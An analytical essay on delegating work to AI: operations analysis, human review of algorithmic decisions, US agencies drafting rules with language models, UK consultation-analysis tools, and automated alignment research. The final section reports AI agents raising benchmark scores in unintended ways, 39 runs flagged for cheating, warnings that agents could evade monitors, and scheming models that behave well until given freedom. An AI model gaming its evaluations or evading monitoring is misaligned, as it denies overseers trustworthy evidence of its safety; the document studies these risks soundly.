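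When people use automated tools, Alderson expects their skill to improve (mostly if they were already proficient), fade from lack of use, or never develop. In his hopeful example, staff at a flight school used to build training schedules by hand and accepted any that worked. A tool now finds the best schedule quickly, so they spend their time comparing outcomes under different conditions, which is closer to formulating the problem. But these staff already knew the school. A recruit who has only seen the tool's schedules may not know which constraints instructors quietly ignore.

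The worry that analysts will never develop some skills is plausible but unproven, because Alderson's evidence comes from other kinds of work and includes no measurements of operations analysts. The history of operations research also suggests a possible benefit. If software does the solving that Ackoff thought dominated university courses, teachers could spend the time on formulating problems, though more of them would need to have done this in practice.

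Alderson is less convincing on the limits of the technology. He argues that language models have a fundamental weakness because they don't build an internal model of the world, and that more data and computing power will not fix it. He cites ChatGPT's poor chess as evidence. But Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic level. Alderson's advice on training does not depend on his claim about language models. In an earlier version of the lecture, *Operations Analysis and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he listed searching, report writing, data analysis and coding as places where AI could help an analyst. Analysts who delegate all four need some other way to learn about a problem first-hand.

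### Whether a human reviewer helps

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each recommendation. Alderson doubts that even expert users will reliably notice when a tool is wrong, and describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed ten past intensive-care cases. They did 53 to 67 per cent better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

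Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that required creating something showed gains. Many experiments used volunteers with little at stake, so the result may not apply to experienced officials.

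Evidence from real decisions is mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the rest did better. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova report a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault gave staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania wrong risk scores for some calls, and they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could check the scores against the caller's account and family records.

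Even a fairly good reviewer can increase errors if the system is usually right. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of those errors but also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 30 cases and spoils 38, so total errors rise from 50 to 58. At this catch rate, the reviewer reduces errors only if they overturn fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the correct decisions (30 ÷ 950). An agency can check whether its reviewers help by sending a random sample of cases to a second, independent investigator. It can't tell from the number of overrides alone, because that doesn't show how many were correct.

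*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show beforehand that the proposed oversight works. The hotline suggests that oversight can work under good conditions, which supports his demand for evidence more than a general belief that reviewers are useless.

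A reviewer who sees only individual cases will also find it hard to question the formulation. In the Robodebt example, a reviewer checking the calculation would divide A$26,000 by 26, get A$1,000 and approve the debt, unless they also asked the woman when she had worked. Carney found the fault because he could ask whether an average proved anything, but his ruling bound the department only in the case before him. A reviewer in that position needs the power to suspend the rule for everyone while somebody else examines it.

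## Handing policy drafting to AI systems

Officials wrote the averaging rule behind Robodebt, and the computers only applied it. American agencies have begun to use language models to help write rules. Congress often passes general laws and leaves agencies to settle the details in regulations, such as how companies must maintain gas pipelines. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires an agency to invite public comments before issuing most rules, and to give reasons for what it decides. A model can draft those reasons in minutes, even if no official has thought about them.

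### How a rule is made

An agency that wants to repeal a rule generally has to write a new one. The process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025).

| Step | What the agency does | Where AI can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and evidence | Decides what needs a rule, or which rule to repeal, and gathers data | Searching for rules to repeal, finding patterns in data |
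| Draft | Writes the proposed text and a preamble that explains it | Writing either or both |
| Public comment | Publishes the proposal and accepts written comments | Commenters and campaigns use it to write |
| Response | Considers the comments and answers the significant ones | Sorting and summarising comments, writing replies |
| Final rule | Publishes the text with a statement of its basis and purpose | Writing the statement |
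| Court review | Defends the rule if someone sues | Legal research on both sides |

### What agencies have done

The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. ProPublica describes a leaked presentation from July 2025 that proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with a program drafting the documents and lawyers editing them. DOGE associates at the housing department also built SweetREX, a tool that looks for parts of regulations that no statute requires, according to *Don’t Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a report for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rule-making. But those parts can still be useful, because Congress often lets an agency choose how to reach a goal. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules for repeal and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some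 First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026).

A more modest use of AI is to search for redundant text. Senator Jon Husted, who led such a project as Ohio's lieutenant governor, estimates that an AI tool will save the state $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar who thinks government underuses AI, said at a Washington event in July 2025 that these tools are generally poor at judging causes, so officials can't rely on them to learn whether a regulation works. Models have improved since then, but often nobody has collected the data needed to tell whether a regulation works.

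The Department of Transportation (DOT) has the best-documented plan for drafting regulations with AI. In December 2025 it demonstrated a version of Google's Gemini to more than 100 employees. Attendees told ProPublica that the presenter expected the model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and called most of a preamble "word salad". He typed in some keywords and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that it lacked the regulation's actual text.

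In January 2026 the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough", according to meeting notes. He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the original idea, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce one. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

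Zerzan's figure of 20 minutes per draft covers only the writing. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 hours to check a draft against the statute, the evidence and past cases. Gemini could produce ten drafts in 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the lawyer would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to check them. The department had meanwhile lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher argues that an agency should use only as much AI text as its staff have time to review properly.

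Other agencies use AI to analyze public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposal, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). DOT's plans describe a system that sorts comments and detects their sentiment. The evidence that agencies use AI to write replies is much weaker. Student Defense, a legal organisation for students, sued the Education Department in October 2025 over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments. In June 2026 it announced further suits because the department had not released records the group had requested in February (Student Defense, 2026).

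### The duty to give reasons

The APA was written long before language models, but a challenger can build an objection to them from its existing duties:

1. An agency must consider the comments and explain the basis and purpose of its rule. It has to answer significant comments, meaning those that raise a point which could change the decision.
2. If the reasoning is inadequate, a court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary" or "capricious".
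3. An agency that uses a computer model must explain the model's assumptions and method. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that the public may have a similar right to learn how an agency used AI, though he accepts that the duty may not cover every use.
4. To argue that an agency used AI improperly on a particular rule, a challenger has to know that it used AI on that rule.
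5. Agencies do not say which rules AI helped to write, and AI text can pass for an official's.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University who once worked in the White House office that reviews regulations, describes this gap in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. Dooling thinks it may have been acceptable not to know who wrote a rule when people could reasonably assume that the agency had written it. In her view, contractors had already weakened that assumption, and AI "undermines it completely".

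Despite this gap, someone can successfully challenge a rule by showing that the agency ignored an important comment or misread a study, even without knowing who wrote the preamble. Secrecy mainly protects a rule that no official seriously considered but whose stated reasons read well. Tara Aida, whom Skerry quotes, worries that the APA treats "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". This proxy worked tolerably well when a preamble took months to write, because someone was likely to notice a weak argument in that time.

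Outsiders have a few ways to find out more. Since 2022, Congress has required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry for a drafting tool doesn't have to name the rules the tool helped write. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, used a public comment on a proposed personnel rule to ask whether the agency had used AI, with what prompts, and how staff had checked the output. Ascher thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to such a comment, even if the law doesn't require them to disclose everything requested.

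Former officials told Bloomberg in August 2026 that courts might overturn actions in which agencies had used AI. At the July 2025 event, Dooling said of agencies' reasoning that "we can't outsource it". Dan Berkowitz, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, predicted that a rule's opponents would ask who had influenced the model and whether an industry had paid for it. Mike Horton, DOT's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, was more concerned about safety and said that going too fast "means people are going to get hurt".

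In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE adopted the answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a court found the cuts unconstitutional and treated ChatGPT's reasons as the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

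The ruling rested on constitutional rights, so it doesn't settle what the APA requires of a rule, but it suggests that an agency can't escape responsibility by blaming the model. The exchanges with ChatGPT were unusually direct evidence of the government's motives, and they emerged in a lawsuit over cuts that the grant holders already knew about. But someone who reads a rule's polished preamble may have no reason to ask for the prompts.

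### Britain's tests of comment analysis

The British government has published more detailed evidence about how well AI sorts comments. It runs about 600 consultations a year, and its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyse the replies. Consult generates a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then labels every answer with the themes it contains.

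The team scores the labels with F1, which is lower when themes are missing or wrongly added. Suppose Consult finds themes A and B in an answer and a reviewer finds A, B and C. All of Consult's labels are right, so its precision is 1, but it has found only two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or (4/3) ÷ (5/3) = 0.8 in this example.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that Consult achieved an average F1 of 0.76 in its first live test, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60 per cent of answers, and their corrections made little difference to which themes ranked highest. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test on 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 against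 a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

The reviewers were correcting labels that Consult had already supplied, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Two people who edit the same draft will often agree with the draft more than with each other, even if the draft is mediocre. Reviewers kept Consult's labels for 73 per cent of answers. If two reviewers did this independently, both would keep the labels in 53 per cent of cases (0.73 × 0.73), and otherwise they would agree only when they happened to make the same change. The two reviewers gave identical labels 65 per cent of the time. Some may also have let doubtful labels stand, since the median review took 19 seconds.

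A fairer test would have people label the answers without seeing the tool's output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* includes such a blind comparison, along with a live pilot, for a separate tool developed with the Alan Turing Institute. According to the UK government summary, that tool analyses responses accurately.

### What a summary keeps and loses

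Counting themes shows officials what many people said, but American law also requires them to answer a significant point that only one person raised. A tool can rank the common themes correctly and still miss that point.

The label "Other" was for relevant answers that fitted none of the themes. In the Scottish test, Consult used it 47 times and reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, but others marked themes missing from the list. Reviewers later said most of these missing themes had appeared in a longer list from Consult, before the process condensed it.

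In the benefits test, reviewers found that 4.5 per cent of answers fitted no listed theme, or about 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main round. The Incubator reasonably concluded that the list had missed no common theme. But any of those answers could contain an objection that ought to change the policy. The test of rankings also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, so on a question with 5,000 answers it would exclude a point that 249 people had made.

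Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments on a pipeline rule, and one engineer points out that the valve it requires fails in extreme cold. A tool that misses her comment but handles the rest correctly is 99.99 per cent accurate. If staff check a random sample of 500 comments, they have a 5 per cent chance of reading hers. Ascher suggests trying the tool on past rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. The agency could choose cases in which a single comment changed the rule and see whether the tool identifies that comment. Ascher thinks agencies should not use the tool where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the analysis.

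People miss comments too, especially in a large batch. Software can read all 10,000, and an agency could use it to find comments with a fact or argument that appears in no other, then have its engineers read those. This would be a better use of AI than counting supporters and opponents. A count would group a hospital that opposes a reporting rule because the deadline is a week too short with one that opposes all reporting, even though the agency could satisfy the first by extending the deadline by a week.

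Counting comments also favors whoever sends the most. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, cites the New York attorney general's finding that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. That was before language models made it easy to word each fake comment differently. More recently, Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving over 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, though this doesn't prove the comments decided the vote. An agency that reads comments for their reasons is harder to overwhelm, because 20,000 versions of one argument need only one answer. It also has less cause to discard comments from people who used AI to help them write.

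### More capable or only busier

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, sees bureaucracy as the way a large society takes in information, reasons about it, makes decisions and remembers them. He argues that AI could make agencies better at all of this and easier to scrutinise. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, replies that Caputo has "modeled the production function but left the objective functions out". In his view, AI increases what an agency can produce without changing what its officials want. If officials have already made a decision for other reasons, AI will help them produce a better-looking justification for it.

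Broughel also expects comments to become less useful. A detailed technical comment used to be expensive to prepare, which suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and some knowledge of the subject. He compares the possible result of AI-written comments to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer a low price for all of them and the owners of good cars stop selling. If 20 of the 50 technical comments on a rule come from people with real knowledge, and AI adds 150 plausible comments from people without it, the informed share falls from 40 to 10 per cent. If officials then stop reading technical comments closely, a firm has little reason to spend $10,000 on a good one.

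That would be a real loss, because comments do affect rules. In a GAO survey that Broughel cites, almost all of the 52 agency offices said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. The survey weakens his suggestion that the public process is largely a formality, although agencies have a reason to say they listen.

In a note on Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that the law will probably have to change. But he thinks Congress, the courts and the public could create those incentives by using advanced AI to check agencies' decisions. The food stamp dispute of the 1970s lends some support to his view, since the Congressional Budget Office adopted the welfare department's models partly to keep the department honest.

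Outsiders using AI might discover that a preamble contradicts a study in the public file, but not that officials made the decision before anyone read the study. Caputo's argument therefore depends heavily on disclosure, which Dooling says agencies don't provide for particular rules. Thevenard, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), recommends that agencies publish their prompts and methods and regularly audit their use of AI. This would help, but an agency could publish every prompt and still not disclose the meeting at which officials made the decision.

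So far, the evidence from DOT favours Broughel, because its general counsel valued speed and volume over quality. But DOT is only one department, and two administration officials told ProPublica they doubted its claim to be leading a wider federal effort. Researchers could test which side is right by comparing how often informed comments change agencies' rules before and after the agencies adopt AI.

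### Whether drafting is separate from deciding

DOT's presenter assumed that officials could decide what they wanted and leave most of the writing to Gemini. A proposed rule on student loans is a useful test of that idea. America's Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme cancels the remaining student debt of people who make ten years of payments while working for government or a qualifying non-profit. In August 2025 the Education Department proposed changes that could exclude people whose employers engage in "substantially illegal activities", a phrase quoted in Duane Morris' *State Coalition Lays Groundwork for Challenge to Department of Education*. Twenty-two attorneys general opposed the proposal in a letter published by the California Attorney General, warning, among other things, that its vague language could discourage people from public service.

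Nobody has shown that AI drafted this proposal. But suppose an official asked a model for a rule to "exclude employers that substantially break the law". The draft would have to settle several questions, or leave them vague:

- Does a court decide that an employer has broken the law, or does the department?
- How much lawbreaking is "substantial"?
- Which part of a large organisation counts as the employer?
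- Do workers keep credit for payments they have already made?

Suppose a county employs 8,000 people, and the dispute concerns one office with 200 staff. If the draft defines the employer as the county, all 8,000 could lose their eligibility, including a nurse in her ninth year of payments who has never dealt with that office. If it defines the employer as the office, only the 200 staff there could lose theirs. An official proofreading either version would find no errors.

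Once officials have answered these questions, a model can do much of the remaining work, such as numbering the sections, checking the cross-references, keeping the definitions consistent and putting the text into plain English. But officials often discover the questions by trying to write the rule. Ascher quotes Dooling's warning that "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". An official who receives a finished definition of "employer" may not think of the county, though they probably would if they had to write the definition themselves.

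Ascher replies that senior officials have always delegated drafting to fallible subordinates. A junior lawyer might also have picked a definition without asking. He suggests putting the same question to a model more than once, because its answers vary and the differences could help officials find undecided questions. For example, if five drafts define the employer in three different ways, the official has found a choice to make. The official could still miss a choice when all five drafts agree, since a model can make the same unstated choice every time.

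A safer procedure is for officials to write down each choice and their reason for it before asking for a draft. Someone else can then check the draft against the list for choices that no official made. This takes much longer than 20 minutes, but the agency could publish the list with the proposal, and the county's nurses could object to the definition of "employer" before it affected them.

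## Handing alignment research to AI systems

An American agency has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect, but AI companies decide largely in private whether a new model is safe to use. They have begun to hand part of the research behind those decisions to AI systems. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to check that they do. If AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do a growing share of this research, they will be gathering the evidence that their own successors are safe.

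Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a common version of the plan. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and think it could go badly wrong. The plan has four steps:

1. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They check that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
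2. The agents help to produce evidence about whether the next, more capable generation is safe.
3. If the evidence is good enough, developers put that generation to work, partly on research into its own successor.
4. People hand over more of the research each time, and take a secondary role once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

Each generation of AI systems helps to assess the next, so one wrong assessment can spoil those that follow. If each assessment had a 95 per cent chance of being right, regardless of the earlier ones, ten would all be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10).

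### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task, roughly, if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate covers AI research and development in general, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude led.

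IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. These ratings may be generous, because Epoch AI's staff found that models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people. The figure can also jump if small increases in Claude's role move many tasks from "collaborating" to "leading" at about the same time.

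*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week examination of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If alignment researchers worked no faster than before, a doubled pace would leave them half as long to study each generation of models.

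Choosing what to work on remains harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code as of May 2026, but treats deciding which problems are worth solving as the work of the company's most senior staff.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Proving a theorem is one example, and writing code for an experiment usually is too. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about the result. Many tasks fall in between.

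Fuzziness alone need not be a serious obstacle. Few people could define a bus exactly, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one, so people can train and check a system that looks for buses. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that people's judgements of the results are systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one may be such a task. Like a wicked problem, it has no final test, but here people may be unable to tell whether they have got what they want even when they agree completely on what that is.

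### Nine agents and a performance gap

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. The researchers had deliberately made the question precise. People may one day face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment used a small language model in place of the people and one about eight times larger in place of the advanced AI.

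The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak teacher labelled the examples, often wrongly, and the strong student learned from those labels. The researchers also knew the true labels, so they could train another copy of the student on them to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

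PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with true labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80 per cent of the time, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent after learning from the weak teacher has a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. One that reaches 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97 and has learned almost as much as it would have from the true labels.

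Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others through a forum.

The agents' progress depended heavily on how people organised them. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or changing how much weight each example received. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because they could no longer try out an idea with little effort before committing to it.

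The comparison gave the agents an advantage over the two researchers. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, at $18,000, a company could afford to repeat the exercise on hundreds of questions of this kind. The agents raised some of their scores in ways the researchers had not intended, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

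The best method transferred well to some other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences was the cause. That may be right, but they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence about how often such discoveries will work on commercial models.

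Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without merely fitting the test. Their own measure, PGR, shows how hard that will be, because calculating it requires a score obtained with true labels. The researchers had those labels because people can already say which chatbot answer they prefer. If a future model's work is too difficult for people to judge, nobody will have the true labels needed to calculate how much of the gap a method has recovered. The researchers would have to trust that a method which worked on questions people can judge also works on the rest.

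Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as whether someone has planned a research project well. That is a sensible reason to start with a well-defined problem, but the experiment did not test whether the methods would help in this way.

### Fixing known failures

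A second experiment, published in August 2026, was closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing and trying ways to retrain a small model, and building on one another's results.

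Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured what share of the gap to a perfect score it closed. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability, because a model can avoid harm by refusing every request, which makes it useless.

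The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are more convincing than the scores the agents were trying to raise, because a method that only fitted the visible benchmarks would probably have failed these tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the distance on deception, while six researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent. But this compares the best methods the agents found with the average of the human ideas. The agents'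 lead over the best human idea on deception was 20 per cent, according to the same summary.

Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a typical random error of two points, the top score would on average be about five points above the methods' true score. A fairer contest would let people revise their ideas for two days with the same computing power. The agents might well win that too, and because they cost about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher, even a narrow win would make them worth using.

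The agents performed similarly in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 that did not. People may have little to add to the search for a method once the benchmarks exist, at least for failures that the literature already covers well. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals used a single approach that was already in the literature.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65 per cent of the distance to a perfect score on an automated audit, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that audit, so the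 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the earlier results on unseen benchmarks. The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures.

A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 agent runs in the main experiment, and none of those attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed.

They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This would already save a great deal of time. But people would still have to answer the fuzzier question of which failures to measure, and some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark for agents to work against.

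### How sound experiments could add up to a wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a later stage, when developers have to combine the research into an overall safety assessment. By this they mean an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. They assume for the sake of argument that none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Their argument has four premises:

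1. Nobody can safely measure the alignment of a very capable AI directly, because that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what they imply.
2. An assessment combines many results whose errors are correlated, and people may not know how strongly.
3. Reviewers will miss some errors, and they will probably find errors in AI-generated research harder to spot than those in human research.
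4. Developers cannot rely on trial and error to reveal what the reviewers missed, because the first sign of an over-optimistic assessment may be the harm it was supposed to rule out.

They conclude that automated research could convince careful people that a dangerous model is safe.

Both Anthropic experiments illustrate the need for proxies, which is hard to dispute. A model that behaves well in an audit may behave differently once it has real responsibilities, and Chen and colleagues accept that their evaluations are only proxies for its behavior then.

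Correlated errors can make a body of research look much more reliable than it is. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models form their goals, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10 per cent. A combined assessment that assumed independence could therefore understate this risk by a factor of about a million, even if the uncertainty given in each paper were correct.

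Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents add to the problem because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots. The April experiment offers some evidence of this, since the agents converged on a few ideas until the researchers pushed them toward different ones. Using models from several companies might help, though many companies train on similar data.

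The claim about reviewers depends on how developers train agents. If developers reward work that human judges approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that judges notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes 75 of the obvious ones. The work is much better, with only 25 errors left, but reviewers who catch only obvious errors now find 20 per cent of the total instead of 80 per cent. If they judge the work by how few errors they find, they will trust it too much.

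Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses a file name from which the model under examination can tell it is being tested. This could change how the model behaves. In the future, agents may offer arguments that no human reviewer can follow. They will also produce more research than people have time to read carefully.

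These are good reasons for concern, but nobody has yet measured whether alignment research by agents contains more undetected errors than comparable research by people. Bowkis and colleagues propose a trial in which one team would have agents hide errors in a collection of papers and another would try to find them with AI assistance. This would show which review methods catch deliberate errors, though these may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

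The lack of a safe trial matters most. Physicists once widely believed that an invisible medium, the aether, carried light waves. They abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and their mistake had harmed nobody. Developers can correct mistakes in alignment research with similar safety while models are weak enough to contain. They can also release a stronger model gradually, with few permissions and close monitoring, which catches errors that show up in small ways first. Gradual release does less against a scheming model that behaves well until it has more freedom, because its good behaviour during the release would be another misleading proxy.

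Bowkis and colleagues want agents that are reliable at fuzzy work from the start, and do not conclude that developers should give up on automation. They discuss two approaches. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But people can't tell whether it has unless they can judge the better tests. The other approach, called scalable oversight, is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim so that a person only has to decide one crucial point. Existing methods assume that the easier judgements can be combined in a simple way, which isn't true when the evidence behind them is correlated.

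### Carlsmith's case for trying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. In a 2025 essay he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as PGR. Much more of it is like biology or physics, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next. These questions are fuzzy, but people have a fairly good record of answering them because they can make predictions and run further experiments. They can't check what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, in this way before they have to rely on it. They can only think and argue about it, and their record there is much weaker.

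On this view, automation may still work for parts of alignment research, even though the field relies on fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that claims to have found the part of a model responsible for deception can predict what altering that part will do, and another researcher can test the prediction. Companies also want AI to do biology and product design, which involve fuzzy judgements too, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Carlsmith warns that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment.

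His first reason for attempting automation is that if AI massively speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time. He therefore proposes to aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then to use it to work out how to make far more capable systems safe. Building this research AI should be no harder than building the more capable systems safely. So if people could solve the whole problem unaided, they could also build the research AI, and with its help they might succeed even if they could not do so alone.

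He would automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. Agents could run many experiments, for example on debate between AI systems or on how training in one area affects behaviour in another. People could then supervise conceptual research using the methods that worked.

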